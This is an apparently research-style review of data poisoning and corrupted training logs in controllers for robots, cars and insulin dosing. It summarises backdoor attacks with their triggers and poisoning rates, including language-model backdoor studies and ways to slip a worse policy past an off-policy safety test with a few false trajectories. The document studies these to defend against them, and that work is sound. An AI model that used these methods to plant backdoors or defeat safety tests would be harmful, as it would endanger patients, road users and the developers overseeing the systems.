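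Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, studied the problem in logged data. Their attacker can alter the log but has no access to the training process or to the system that the controller will run. They poisoned logs for three simulated robots and a simulated car, then trained controllers on them with nine algorithms. They corrupted 10 per cent of transitions, chosen at random, so the attack didn't depend on finding influential records.

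Without the trigger, the controllers performed only 3.4 per cent worse on average than controllers trained on clean logs. When the trigger was present for 20 steps in a row, average performance fell by 63, 54 and 65 per cent on the robots and by 47 per cent on the car. All nine algorithms were vulnerable, with average performance losses of 60 per cent for behaviour cloning, 53 per cent for implicit Q-learning and 50 per cent for conservative Q-learning. Pessimism about actions missing from the log helped little, because the poisoned log contained the harmful actions.

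The trigger did much less harm when it was spread out over time. When Gong and colleagues showed it to the robots for 20 single steps, 50 steps apart, instead of 20 steps in a row, performance fell by only 28, 13 and 15 per cent. The robots could probably recover from one bad action but not from 20 in a row. A test that shows a suspected trigger only briefly could therefore underestimate the harm.

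Further training on clean records did little to remove the backdoors, changing performance under the trigger by between −0.9 and +8.1 per cent. Methods for detecting backdoors were unreliable too. One of them, activation clustering, groups records by the response they produce inside the network. On the car, it found every poisoned record without a false alarm when the algorithm was conservative Q-learning, but none with three of the other algorithms. Developers therefore can't assume that a check that works for one algorithm will work for another on the same log.

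Gong and colleagues tried no rate below ten per cent, so we can't determine the smallest fraction that works from their results. At ten per cent, an attacker would need enough control over the data to corrupt 10,000 transitions in the driving log and 200,000 in the largest robot log, which are large amounts.

### Driving

Later work found effective attacks at lower rates. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) added a small red patch to some of the images in which a driver was accelerating and left the recorded actions unchanged. When 5 per cent of those images, or 2.31 per cent of the whole dataset, had the patch, it controlled the cloned policy's action almost 100 per cent of the time. In ordinary driving, the policy scored close to a clean one. An auditor who compared the recorded actions with what the driver did would find no errors.

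A trigger can be the movement of other traffic rather than a mark on an image. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes attacks in which the controller makes a sudden left turn when, for example, two vehicles pass the car at the same time. The study tested corruption rates from 10 to 40 per cent. Higher rates made the controller respond to the trigger more often but also made its ordinary driving worse, which would give a developer a chance to notice. Triggers that involved more vehicles needed a higher rate to work equally well.

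*BadDreamer* (2026) describes an attack on a driving system's world model, the component that generates video predicting the next few moments. Another component uses this prediction to plan the car's path. The attacker corrupts the videos used for fine-tuning but has no access to the recorded driving actions. The trigger is a delivery rider in a yellow helmet. The poisoned world model removes the rider from its prediction, so the planner may not steer around him. The attack changed the planned path in 86 per cent of cases. It was much stronger at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent than at 2.5 per cent, the two rates tested. The system's ordinary error in predicting paths remained about the same.

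Corrupting a small fraction of the training data is not always enough. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attack on a model that answers questions about road scenes. The attack was meant to make the model give very long, slow answers whenever a faint reflection appeared in the image. For one of the reflections, it succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of the training data were corrupt, and 71 per cent of the time when 20 per cent were. The success of the attacks in other studies with only 1 or 2 per cent of the data corrupted therefore depends on the trigger, the model and what the attacker wants the model to do.

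### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often fine-tune these models on only a few hundred demonstrations, so a handful of bad demonstrations can be a noticeable share of the data.

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested data poisoning on a physical robot arm that had to pick up a toy brick and put it on a marked square. They fine-tuned three models on the same 320 clean demonstrations, adding no poisoned demonstrations for the first, one for the second, and three for the third. The trigger was an unusual word in the instruction. The attacker needed only to add demonstrations and didn't touch the training process.

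All three models succeeded about half the time when the instruction didn't contain the word. When it did, their results in 90 trials each were as follows.

| Poisoned demonstrations | Share of all demonstrations | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The first row shows that an unfamiliar word reduced the success rate from 50 to 28 per cent even without any poisoning, so the single poisoned demonstration explains only the further fall to 7 per cent. The effect of three poisoned demonstrations is clearer, because the arm moved to a fixed position and stayed there. With one, it still moved roughly towards the brick but failed to complete the task. The experiment used one robot, one task and one trained model at each level, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

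Making a robot carry out a different task is much harder than making it stop. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder attack in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, for example making a robot pick up and place a cup when the instruction mentions a bowl. The robot has to approach, grasp, carry and put down the wrong object, and a mistake at any stage can make the attack fail. With 1 per cent of demonstrations poisoned, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78 per cent of simulated trials, averaged over four models and four sets of tasks. The attack also worked in physical trials. The poisoned models' success rate on ordinary tasks was about 4 percentage points below the published figures for clean models.

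But Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the model and runs the fine-tuning, which gives far more control than adding bad demonstrations to a dataset. They compared their method with two earlier attacks that use ordinary training on a mix of clean and poisoned demonstrations. At the same 1 per cent, these attacks averaged between 7.7 and 17.9 per cent success, depending on the model. Most of the 78 per cent success rate therefore comes from controlling how the trigger looks and how the model trains. A developer who fine-tunes the model in-house would not face that version of the attack.

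### How small a fraction has worked

The next table lists the smallest share of corrupted training data that was effective in each controller study. The entries aren't directly comparable because the attackers had different goals and several studies didn't test for a minimum.

| Study | Corrupted share | Unit | What the attacker knows or controls | Effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2.5% (10 of 400) | transitions, rewards only | the whole log and the learning method | vehicle drives to the wrong place | simulated |
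| Kiourti and colleagues | 0.025% (20,000 of 80 million) | states during live training | states and rewards as the agent trains | chosen action under the trigger | simulated |
| Gong and colleagues | 10% (lowest tried) | transitions | the log only | performance falls 47–65% under the trigger | simulated |
| *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* | 2.31% | transitions, images only | images in the log | chosen action under the trigger | simulated |
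| Huang and colleagues | 1% | demonstrations | the model, the data and the training | robot completes a different task | simulated and physical |
| Bühler and Schutera | 0.9% (3 of 323) | demonstrations | can add demonstrations | robot stops working under the trigger | physical |

The corrupted shares differ by a factor of 400, but ranking the experiments by number of corrupted records gives a quite different order. Kiourti and colleagues corrupted the smallest share but needed 20,000 altered states. Bühler and Schutera needed three demonstrations, but each is 15 seconds long, so together they would contain 1,350 transitions if the arm recorded 30 steps a second.

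### Does the fraction matter, or the count?

Collecting more clean data reduces the damage from poisoned records only if that damage depends on the fraction of the dataset that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned records, a larger dataset just gives an attacker more places to insert them.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their fraction comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment of this kind, run by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger models generally trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or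 500 poisoned documents, meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one.

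Souly and colleagues then varied the fraction directly by continuing the training of a partly trained model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on data of which between 0.1 and 5 per cent was poisoned. This time the trigger was meant to switch the output from English to German. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, whatever the fraction. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. A backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

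However, little of the clean data in these experiments conflicted with what the poisoned data taught. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of it doesn't teach the model to do anything different when the phrase appears. In the fine-tuning experiments, the extra clean examples were harmless requests. The number of harmful requests that the model was taught to refuse always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so half of the examples with harmful requests were poisoned at every dataset size.

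Unlike backdoors, attacks without a trigger have to outweigh clean records of the same situation, so the total change in the theorem of Ma and colleagues grows with the size of the log. The two results are compatible if an attack's success depends on the share of wrong records among those that bear on the same decision. That share can be close to 100 per cent for a backdoor, however large the log is. In an attack on ordinary driving or dosing, it falls as the developer adds accurate records of the situation under attack, but records of other situations do not lower it.

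Corrupted data can also make medical language models less reliable without a trigger. Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing 0.001 per cent of the words and word fragments in a training set with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The models' scores on standard medical tests didn't reveal the problem. Because the false articles compete with accurate text on the same subjects, an attacker may well need more of them if the training set contains more of that accurate text. A result stated as a share of one training set can't show whether this is true.

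The finding about counts is less general than some later writing suggests. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites the 250-document result and states that the effectiveness of poisoning depends on the absolute number of samples, not the rate. But Souly and colleagues point out that they studied only a narrow set of simple backdoors and that more complex behaviour may need more data. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally apply after the first stage. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also derives scaling rules that differ between regimes, which is a mathematical reason to doubt that one rule covers every case.

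### Why the result may not carry over to controllers

None of these controller studies kept the number of poisoned demonstrations fixed while greatly increasing the number of clean ones, which would separate the effect of count from that of fraction. Bühler and Schutera increased the poisoned demonstrations from one to three against the same 320 clean ones, so count and fraction rose together. They say it is an open question whether a near-constant number of poisoned demonstrations would be enough in larger robot datasets.

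A community collection that Bühler and Schutera describe contains about 22,900 demonstrations. If an attack's success depends on the fraction poisoned, and 1 per cent is needed, the attacker would have to poison about 230 demonstrations. If success depends on the number instead, three might be enough, or 0.013 per cent of the collection.

One reason for caution is the way developers train robots. A language model usually sees each document about once in its main training, so 250 poisoned documents mean about 250 exposures. Robot developers often fine-tune for a fixed number of steps and go over a small dataset many times. If training draws a million demonstrations at random, with repeats, three poisoned demonstrations would come up about 9,300 times in a dataset of 323 but only about 94 times in a dataset of 32,003. If the number of exposures determines whether the model learns the backdoor,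 the poisoned fraction matters unless the developer trains for longer on the larger dataset.

Clean demonstrations may also interfere with the backdoor. Huang and colleagues found that in ordinary training the clean demonstrations dominate the model's updates and sometimes push the model in the opposite direction to the poisoned ones. The weak results of the two earlier attacks at 1 per cent fit this explanation. It may apply especially to long tasks, where the model has to learn a whole sequence of movements from a few examples, which is much more than a robot arm needs to learn if it only has to freeze.

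This does not prove that controllers are safer than language models. A gibberish answer is easy to recognise and usually harmless, but a controller can do serious damage with one wrong action at the wrong moment. Until someone tests controllers with a fixed number of corrupted examples in increasingly large datasets, it would be unwise to assume that a large dataset protects them against backdoors.

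### What attackers can do with less access

Many of these experiments arguably give the attacker too much knowledge and control. An outsider is unlikely to know exactly how a hospital will train its dosing policy, and even less likely to run the training. But several studies removed some of these advantages, and the attacks often still worked.

Kiourti and colleagues compared an attacker who could override the agent's actions during training with one who could alter only the game images and rewards. The extra control made almost no difference in Breakout, where agents shown the trigger lost a life after 24 steps on average if the stronger attacker had poisoned them and after 26 if the weaker one had. The attacker in *BAFFLE* had access only to the log, and the one in Bühler and Schutera's experiment only contributed demonstrations.

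*State Backdoor* (2026) assumes an attacker who can see a robot arm's training data but knows nothing about the model or how the developer will train it. The attacker uses a substitute model to prepare the poisoned data. The trigger is the arm's starting position, and it makes the robot fail at its task, for example by dropping an object or missing the bin. The attack may need a lot of poisoned data. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) used a poisoning rate of 20 per cent when it reproduced this attack for comparison, but 2 per cent for two other published attacks.

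Other attacks depend heavily on access to the training process. *TrojanTO* (2025) studies controllers that learn to generate whole trajectories. It tested poisoning 10 to 90 per cent of the logged trajectories, and this didn't succeed in all of the simulated environments, so even a very large corrupted fraction doesn't guarantee an attacker success. The paper's own method, which poisons the batches of data during training, worked in all three environments.

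These results suggest that an attacker with access only to the data can often make a controller fail, but has much more trouble making it carry out a complicated plan. This offers limited reassurance about safety, because the better of the two ordinary attacks that Huang and colleagues tested still completed the attacker's task in about 15 per cent of trials. Their measure also counts only complete successes, so an attack would be recorded as a failure even if the robot grabbed the wrong object and dropped it on someone.

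The attacker also needs the controller to encounter the trigger after deployment. A patch on a camera image could require tampering with the camera or the surroundings, while an arm's starting position or two cars passing at once might occur by chance. Triggers can also be less specific than the attacker intended. In *BadDreamer*, a rider in blue clothes set off the backdoor in 25 per cent of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31 per cent, although neither was the trigger.

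## How corruption enters real logs

The developer of a real controller doesn't know the error rate in its logs, whereas researchers who corrupt a log on purpose choose the rate, often 10 or 30 per cent. The developer has to rely on audits, which find only the errors their checks can detect. Published audits cover some stages between the sensor and the training set much better than others.

### Sensors and clocks

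Dropouts are the easiest sensor fault to count, because the timestamps show the gap. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes a collection of phone videos of people doing skilled work, intended for training robots. In 5.5 per cent of its episodes, at least one interval between frames is more than 1.5 times the normal length. The share of frames affected is probably much smaller, since an episode is counted even if it has only one long interval. Calibration drift is harder to detect. If a pressure sensor drifts upward by 1 per cent a month, each day's readings look plausible, and only a second measurement of the same pressure would reveal the error.

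Clock errors pair an action with the wrong state. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), on a robot model trained on pooled data, lists unsynchronised clocks and lost network packets among the causes of such mismatches. In *HubEgo-100K*, the timing drifts from the nominal frame rate by a median of 0.017 seconds over an episode, and by more than 0.155 seconds in the worst 5 per cent of episodes. If a driving log were off by 0.155 seconds, it would place a car travelling at 30 metres a second almost 5 metres from where it was when the driver braked.

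The program that prepares the log can also misalign its entries. Suppose a nurse gives insulin at 10:10 and measures glucose at 10:50. A program that groups data by the hour puts both under 10 o'clock, and the learning algorithm may then treat the later reading as the reason for the dose, although the dose had already begun to lower the patient's glucose. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, which summarises a paper on sepsis treatment, claims that misalignment during preprocessing affects over 80 per cent of the earlier literature and leads to inappropriate recommendations in nearly half of patient states, but a vendor's summary is weak evidence for such large figures. Frost and colleagues conclude more narrowly from their simulated trial that forcing irregular treatment decisions into fixed time steps can produce policies that adapt poorly when the timing varies.

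### Actions that differ from what happened

Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, compared the electronic records of 27 children on ventilators with what a researcher saw on the bedside machines. The recorded ventilator mode was correct in 95.5 per cent of 110 observations. The recorded doses of continuously infused drugs were correct only about 31 per cent of the time, averaged over patients.

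The hospital kept one table of drug orders and another of drug administrations. Choosing one over the other wouldn't have helped, because each matched what was running at the bedside only about 31 per cent of the time. In the order table, 97 of the 208 errors were wrong doses. In the administration table, 175 of the 199 errors were either drugs running without an entry or entries for drugs that were not running.

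These figures may overstate the share of false entries. The study compared each observation with the entry nearest in time, which could be up to 24 hours away, so a nurse may have changed some of the doses in between. It also covered only one unit and did not include insulin. Even so, omissions on this scale would mislead a learning algorithm. If the log leaves out norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, the algorithm may attribute the rise to another drug the patient received at the time.

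Unit errors can be large and consistent. Doctors prescribe many children's drugs by weight, and *Using a computerized provider order entry system to meet the unique prescribing* warns that staff who think in pounds but dose in kilograms could give more than double the intended dose. One wrong weight in a child's chart can distort every dose calculated from it. Robot logs have a similar problem with sign conventions. Training a policy on pooled public robot datasets in *SCAP* (2026) required converting gripper values that differed in range and direction. Without the conversion, the same value could mean "open" in one dataset and "close" in another.

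When a person supervises a machine, the log also has to record which of them acted. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, describes several systems in which a person takes over from a learned policy that is close to failing. The corrections are valuable training data only if the log marks them as human.

Suppose a car's controller approaches pedestrians too fast on 50 occasions, and a safety driver brakes in time on all of them. A hard stop carries a penalty of 1 and a crash a penalty of 100. If the log attributes the braking to the controller, the average penalty for approaching too fast appears to be 1. If, without the driver, the controller would have crashed on 20 occasions and stopped hard on the other 30, the true average is 40.6. Every speed, position and braking force in this log is correct, so checking those values would not reveal the error.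 The survey gives no error rate for records of who was in control.

### Runs that never reach the log

Developers often leave failed runs out of a log. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) describes quality-control staff who check each recorded run against twelve criteria, including sensor faults, unintended contact and failed tasks, then discard or re-record the problem runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends treating failed tasks differently from sensor faults. A dropped cup and a frozen camera both produce an unsuccessful run, but only the run with the dropped cup contains useful information about behaviour.

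Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Rollout then Recycle*, released every run from a test of seven robot policies on 12 tabletop tasks. The collection has 600 human demonstrations and 3,118 policy runs, and 73 per cent of the policy runs failed. Removing the failed runs would have deleted more than 60 per cent of the collection. Liu and colleagues count missing records as errors, so by their definition this would be heavy corruption, even though every remaining record was accurate. The failure rate is weak evidence about other robots, because the test used low-cost arms and each policy had only 50 demonstrations per task.

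### Wrong labels

A driving controller's state includes the positions of nearby vehicles and people, which often come from a perception model trained on human labels. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) checked labels from commercial vendors. They found errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes in a public driving dataset from Lyft. In a single 15-second scene from an internal dataset, the labellers had completely missed 24 objects. The labellers also missed a motorcycle that was close to the car and visible for less than a second, and the first internal audit did not catch the error.

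Kang and colleagues don't say how many objects the scenes contained, so these counts don't show what share of the labels were wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, estimates that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. This is a lower bound because people reviewed only the labels an algorithm had flagged. The test sets are general machine learning benchmarks rather than control logs, but developers had trusted their labels for years.

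In robot data, a competent movement can be paired with the wrong written instruction, such as "open the oven" when the robot closes it. Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* that such runs pass standard quality filters because nothing is wrong with the movement. They gave 30 per cent of runs a wrong instruction to test their detection method, so the figure is not a natural error rate.

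Outcome labels can be wrong too. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines 500 simulated runs on each of two tasks, all of which the robot had reported as successes. In fact, 238 runs on one task and 159 on the other were failures. These rates depend on how the simulations varied the position and friction of the objects.

### Merging datasets

Records that are correct on their own can become wrong or useless when combined. *Integrating and Evaluating the Data Quality and Utility of Smart Pump Information* describes an attempt to link infusion-pump logs with patient records. The patient or the drug was missing from 29 to 34 per cent of the pump data, which made that data invalid. Staff had mistyped patient numbers, and they sometimes ran the pump without naming a drug when they couldn't find it in the pump's library. The gaps are therefore most common for drugs that the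 library lacks.

*Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* treats the pump's data as the best evidence of what the patient received. When the link between the pump and the chart works, comparing the two can show whether the patient got a wrong dose or the staff only documented the dose wrongly.

Robot datasets measure the position of the robot's hand from different reference points. In the data kept for *SCAP*, 70 per cent of the hours use the robot's base or torso, 23 per cent use a camera on its head, and 2.9 per cent use a point that couldn't be determined. A developer who merged datasets without accounting for this would train on inconsistent positions, even though each was accurate in its original dataset.

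*SCAP* and *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* both audited large collections of robot data, with several sources in common. The table gives the share of hours each excluded.

| Source | *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* | *SCAP* |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World Beta | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| AgiBot World 2026 | 0.3% | 11.4% |
| ABC-130k | 0.2% | 60.2% |
| Galaxea | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| InternData-A1 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
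| RoboMIND 1.0 | 0.07% | 80.8% |
| Whole collection | 1.3% of 10,208 hours | 32.9% of 14,676 hours |

Most of the difference comes from how the teams treated records they couldn't check, although they also didn't process exactly the same parts of each source. The *SCAP* team excluded 2,421 hours with no data on the hand's position and another 2,001 hours that it couldn't validate. Its remaining checks removed about 410 hours, or 2.8 per cent. When the data needed for a check were missing, the other team skipped the check and kept the record. Using 1.3 per cent as the corruption fraction therefore means treating unchecked records as clean, while using 33 per cent means treating them all as corrupt.

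Records that pass checks can still contain large errors. One check in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* finds the range containing the middle 98 per cent of a sensor's values, then accepts any value up to ten times that range's width beyond either end. For a joint that normally moves between −1 and 1 radian, it accepts values from −21 to 21. An angle with the wrong sign would pass, as would an angle of 0.3 radians recorded in degrees as 17. A separate check, which calculates the hand's position from the joint angles, could catch both errors if the log also contains the measured position for comparison.

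The check that compares states with actions allows for a lag of up to 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames a second, so it wouldn't flag a constant clock error shorter than that. The audit can also flag good data. Up to 93 of the 135 hours it excluded had a mismatch between joint angles and hand position, which can result from an error in the auditors' model of the robot.

### Retraining on the system's own output

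Many developers let a policy run, keep its successful attempts and train the next version on them. Suppose a robot tries to insert a peg 1,000 times. It succeeds 600 times, leaves the peg almost inserted 120 times and fails obviously 280 times. If an automatic success detector accepts the 120 near misses, they make up 17 per cent of the 720 runs it keeps. A policy trained on these runs may produce more near misses. If its next 1,000 attempts include 600 successes and 200 near misses, and the detector again accepts the near misses, their share of the kept runs rises to 25 per cent.

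The detector's success count would rise from 720 to 800, so the developer would see an improvement. *Physical AI* recommends measuring how often such detectors wrongly accept or reject a run. Human review of a random sample of accepted runs would be enough to estimate how often they wrongly accept one.

### Why errors cluster

Many of these errors share a cause, such as a single sensor, conversion program or operator's habit. Errors with the same cause tend to affect similar records, so the overall error rate can be a poor guide to the error rate in a particular situation.

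Suppose a log has a million driving records, 2,000 of them from icy roads, and 0.1 per cent of the log, or 1,000 records, is wrong. If the errors fell at random, about two would be on ice. But if all the icy records come from one northern depot, and half of them are from cars whose wheel-speed sensors fail in the cold, all 1,000 errors could be on ice. Half of the icy records would then be wrong, and even their median could be unreliable.

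The audits found errors clustered in this way. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, the partly simulated InternData-A1 supplied 36 per cent of the hours but 76 per cent of the excluded hours. Pham and colleagues found a median error rate of 0 per cent for heparin in the order table and 100 per cent for midazolam and epinephrine. Kang and colleagues found many objects that labellers had missed throughout a scene, but only one case of a missing label for an object that the labellers had otherwise labelled. Errors in driving labels can therefore remove a whole encounter rather than a single frame.

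Error rates also differ between hospitals. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* reports rates from 2.7 to 24.4 per cent of infusions across English hospital trusts. These are errors in giving the infusion, so they corrupt a log only if it records what the doctor ordered instead of what the patient received. A developer who pools data from such hospitals would get an average error rate that fits few of them. If one hospital treats most of the patients with a rare condition, its error rate matters more for that condition than the average does.

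Clustering makes random spot checks less useful. In the icy-road example, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors. A sample of 30 icy-road records would contain about 15. Checking vehicles at random isn't much better. If one car in a fleet of 200 has a faulty sensor, an auditor who inspects 20 cars will miss it nine times out of ten.

But clustered errors are easier to repair once someone finds them. A developer who traces a wrong record to a faulty sensor can correct or remove everything from that sensor. This works only if the log identifies the device, site and operator for each record, and those details can easily be lost when logs are merged.

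### Routes for deliberate corruption

Public datasets are the best-documented route. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two ways to ensure that malicious examples enter datasets collected from the web. The first works because many datasets are not fixed files, so their contents can change after the publisher has checked them. The second exploits the timing of the snapshots that dataset builders take. The researchers examined whether both were feasible on 10 popular datasets, supplied integrity checks for the most popular download tool, and proposed making snapshots less predictable.

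Those datasets contain web content rather than control logs, but robot developers also pool data from many sources. *SCAP* kept data from 3,579 repositories, so someone who controlled one of average size would control about 0.03 per cent of the data. Checks designed for accidental faults might not detect deliberate corruption. The four main checks in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* examine recorded motion, and a backdoor that adds a patch to camera images leaves the motion unchanged.

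Contractors have access to the logs because developers send them data to label. In the study by Kang and colleagues, the vendors' mistakes were honest, as far as anyone knows, but the organisation couldn't afford to audit every label, and missed objects got through. A labeller who deliberately left out motorcycles would have had a good chance of escaping notice, although the study doesn't test this.

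Fleet uploads can carry corrupted data into the logs because they come from vehicles or robots that customers own and can modify. The evidence for this route is indirect. Bühler and Schutera showed that adding a few demonstrations can be enough to make a robot arm fail, but they didn't send the demonstrations through a manufacturer's upload system, which might reject them.

Insiders already have permission to write to the log. In the pump study, staff entered so many invalid patient numbers by accident that a few deliberate ones would hardly stand out. An insider with database access could also change records in bulk, as attacks like the one in *BAFFLE* require.

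### Field failures

None of these studies traces a field failure of a learned controller to corrupted training logs, though accident reports or company files may contain such a case. For web data, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack in 2023. The news site ExecutiveGov has since reported on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that researchers accuse of trying to make chatbots repeat propaganda. Popular chatbots cite the network's sites, but chatbots can find sites through live search, so the citations don't prove that the network corrupted any training data.

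The lack of a documented failure caused by corrupted logs is weak evidence that they are harmless. Many of these controllers have had no chance to fail in use. In medicine, for example, developers usually test them only on logs. To trace a failure to corrupted records, investigators would need the original training log, and those records may describe a different situation from the one in which the controller failed.

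Experience with other AI systems suggests that data problems often surface late. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States about "data cascades", in which data problems compound and cause harm later. According to *Sambasivan et al. 2021*, a set of reading notes on the paper, 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more in a project, which would be 49 and 24 people. The interviewees worked in fields such as health and conservation, and most were probably not building controllers.

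If corrupted logs had caused five accidents, and each investigation had a one in ten chance of finding the cause, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of the five was traced to the logs. The lack of known cases therefore doesn't rule out a handful of accidents, but it is evidence that corrupted logs don't often cause easily traced failures, at least in systems that many people use and investigators examine closely.

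## Safety tests computed from corrupted logs

Developers often test a policy on the same kind of log they trained it on, so corruption that makes the policy dangerous can also make it look safe in testing. Suppose a glucose meter reads 90 mg/dL whenever the true level is 60. A policy trained on its readings may learn to give insulin to patients whose glucose is already low, and if the developer tests the policy on more records from the same meter, those patients will seem to be fine.

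Holding back part of a log for testing doesn't keep corrupted data out of the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model must pass a safety test on data that wasn't used to choose it. This stops a model from passing because it fits the quirks of its training examples. But if 1 per cent of a log is wrong, a random split leaves about 1 per cent wrong in each part. The method also uses the same learned cost model to score harm in training and testing, so both could miss a kind of harm that the cost model's human labellers misjudged.

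### How importance sampling scores an untried policy

Importance sampling is a common form of off-policy evaluation. Suppose clinicians gave 4 units in a certain state 20 per cent of the time, and a new policy would do so 80 per cent of the time. Trajectories with that choice are four times too rare in the log, so each one counts four times. For a whole run, the weight is the product of these ratios over all its steps:

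*w* = ∏ π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_log(*a* | *s*).

The estimate is the average of *w* times the return over all logged trajectories. It is correct on average because the probability of a trajectory is the probability of the policy's actions times the probability of the patient's responses. The patient's responses follow the same rules under both policies, so their probabilities cancel in the ratio. Multiplying a trajectory's frequency in the log by *w* therefore gives its frequency under the new policy.

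The weights average 1 on a clean log, but a few can be very large. Five steps with a ratio of 4 multiply to a weight of 1,024. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and one of a log's 1,000 trajectories is false, with a weight of 1,000 and a return of 1. That trajectory alone adds 1 to the average, which is the entire range of possible returns. If the developer caps all weights at 10, it adds at most 0.01.

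The cap also lowers large weights on genuine trajectories, so it makes some good policies look worse than they are. When returns can't be negative, this at least errs on the side of caution.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This keeps the estimate within the range of the returns and usually requires less data, but one false trajectory can still distort the estimate. If the other 999 weights average 1, the false trajectory has half of the total weight, and a policy whose true value is 0.15 is estimated at 0.58.

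A developer who is about to collect a new log can design the logging policy to keep the weights small. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes how to choose action probabilities during data collection to minimise the error of later estimates. If the logging policy gave every available action a probability of at least 10 per cent, no single step could multiply a weight by more than 10.

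### One false trajectory in a Seldonian safety test

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) proposed Seldonian algorithms in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. The user defines an undesirable behaviour and a tolerance δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy with that behaviour must be at most δ. In 200 trials with simulated diabetes patients, an ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made dangerously low glucose more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial treatment after three to six months of data.

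Many of these algorithms rely on a safety test, which computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's expected return:

average weighted return − *b* √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

Here *n* is the number of trajectories and *b* is the largest possible weighted return. The new policy passes if the bound is at least as high as the old policy's return. Otherwise the old policy stays in place.

In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) measured how many false trajectories an attacker must add to a log before a worse policy passes the safety test. The attacker knows the log, the old and new policies, and every detail of the test, and gives each false trajectory the largest possible weight and return. The experiments used two logs of 1,500 genuine trajectories. In the first, an agent crosses a grid of nine squares, and the old and new policies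 have true returns of about 0.797 and 0.728. In the second, the policy chooses two settings of a calculator that sets a simulated diabetes patient's insulin doses before meals, and the true returns are 0.218 and 0.145.

With weighted importance sampling, one false trajectory, less than 0.07 per cent of the log, was enough to get the worse policy approved in both experiments. With ordinary importance sampling, it took 49 false trajectories, or 3.2 per cent. Ozisik and Thomas compare that amount to a morning's data from a wrongly configured insulin pump.

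The ordinary test isn't really 49 times safer. With 1,500 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the formula subtracts a margin of about 0.032*b*. Once *b* exceeds about 32, that margin is larger than any possible return, so the test rejects almost every policy, good or bad. The 49th false trajectory is the one that takes the false returns past the margin. The false returns and the margin are both proportional to *b*, so the number of false trajectories needed was the same in both experiments. That number grows only with the square root of the log's size. For 150,000 trajectories, it is about 475, or 0.3 per cent. A larger log therefore makes the test more precise but lowers the share of false trajectories it can withstand.

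An accident could also produce such trajectories. Suppose a faulty pump records 8 units when it delivers 2. If the new policy favours 8 units and clinicians almost never give that dose, those records get large weights. They also show good returns, because the patients actually received a safe dose.

### Capping the weights with Panacea

Ozisik and Thomas define a security level, α (unrelated to the learning rate in Q-learning), which limits how far *k* false trajectories can raise the lower bound. A developer who raises the pass mark by α restores the original guarantee. Without a cap on the weights, α can be about 1 for the weighted test and far larger for the ordinary one.

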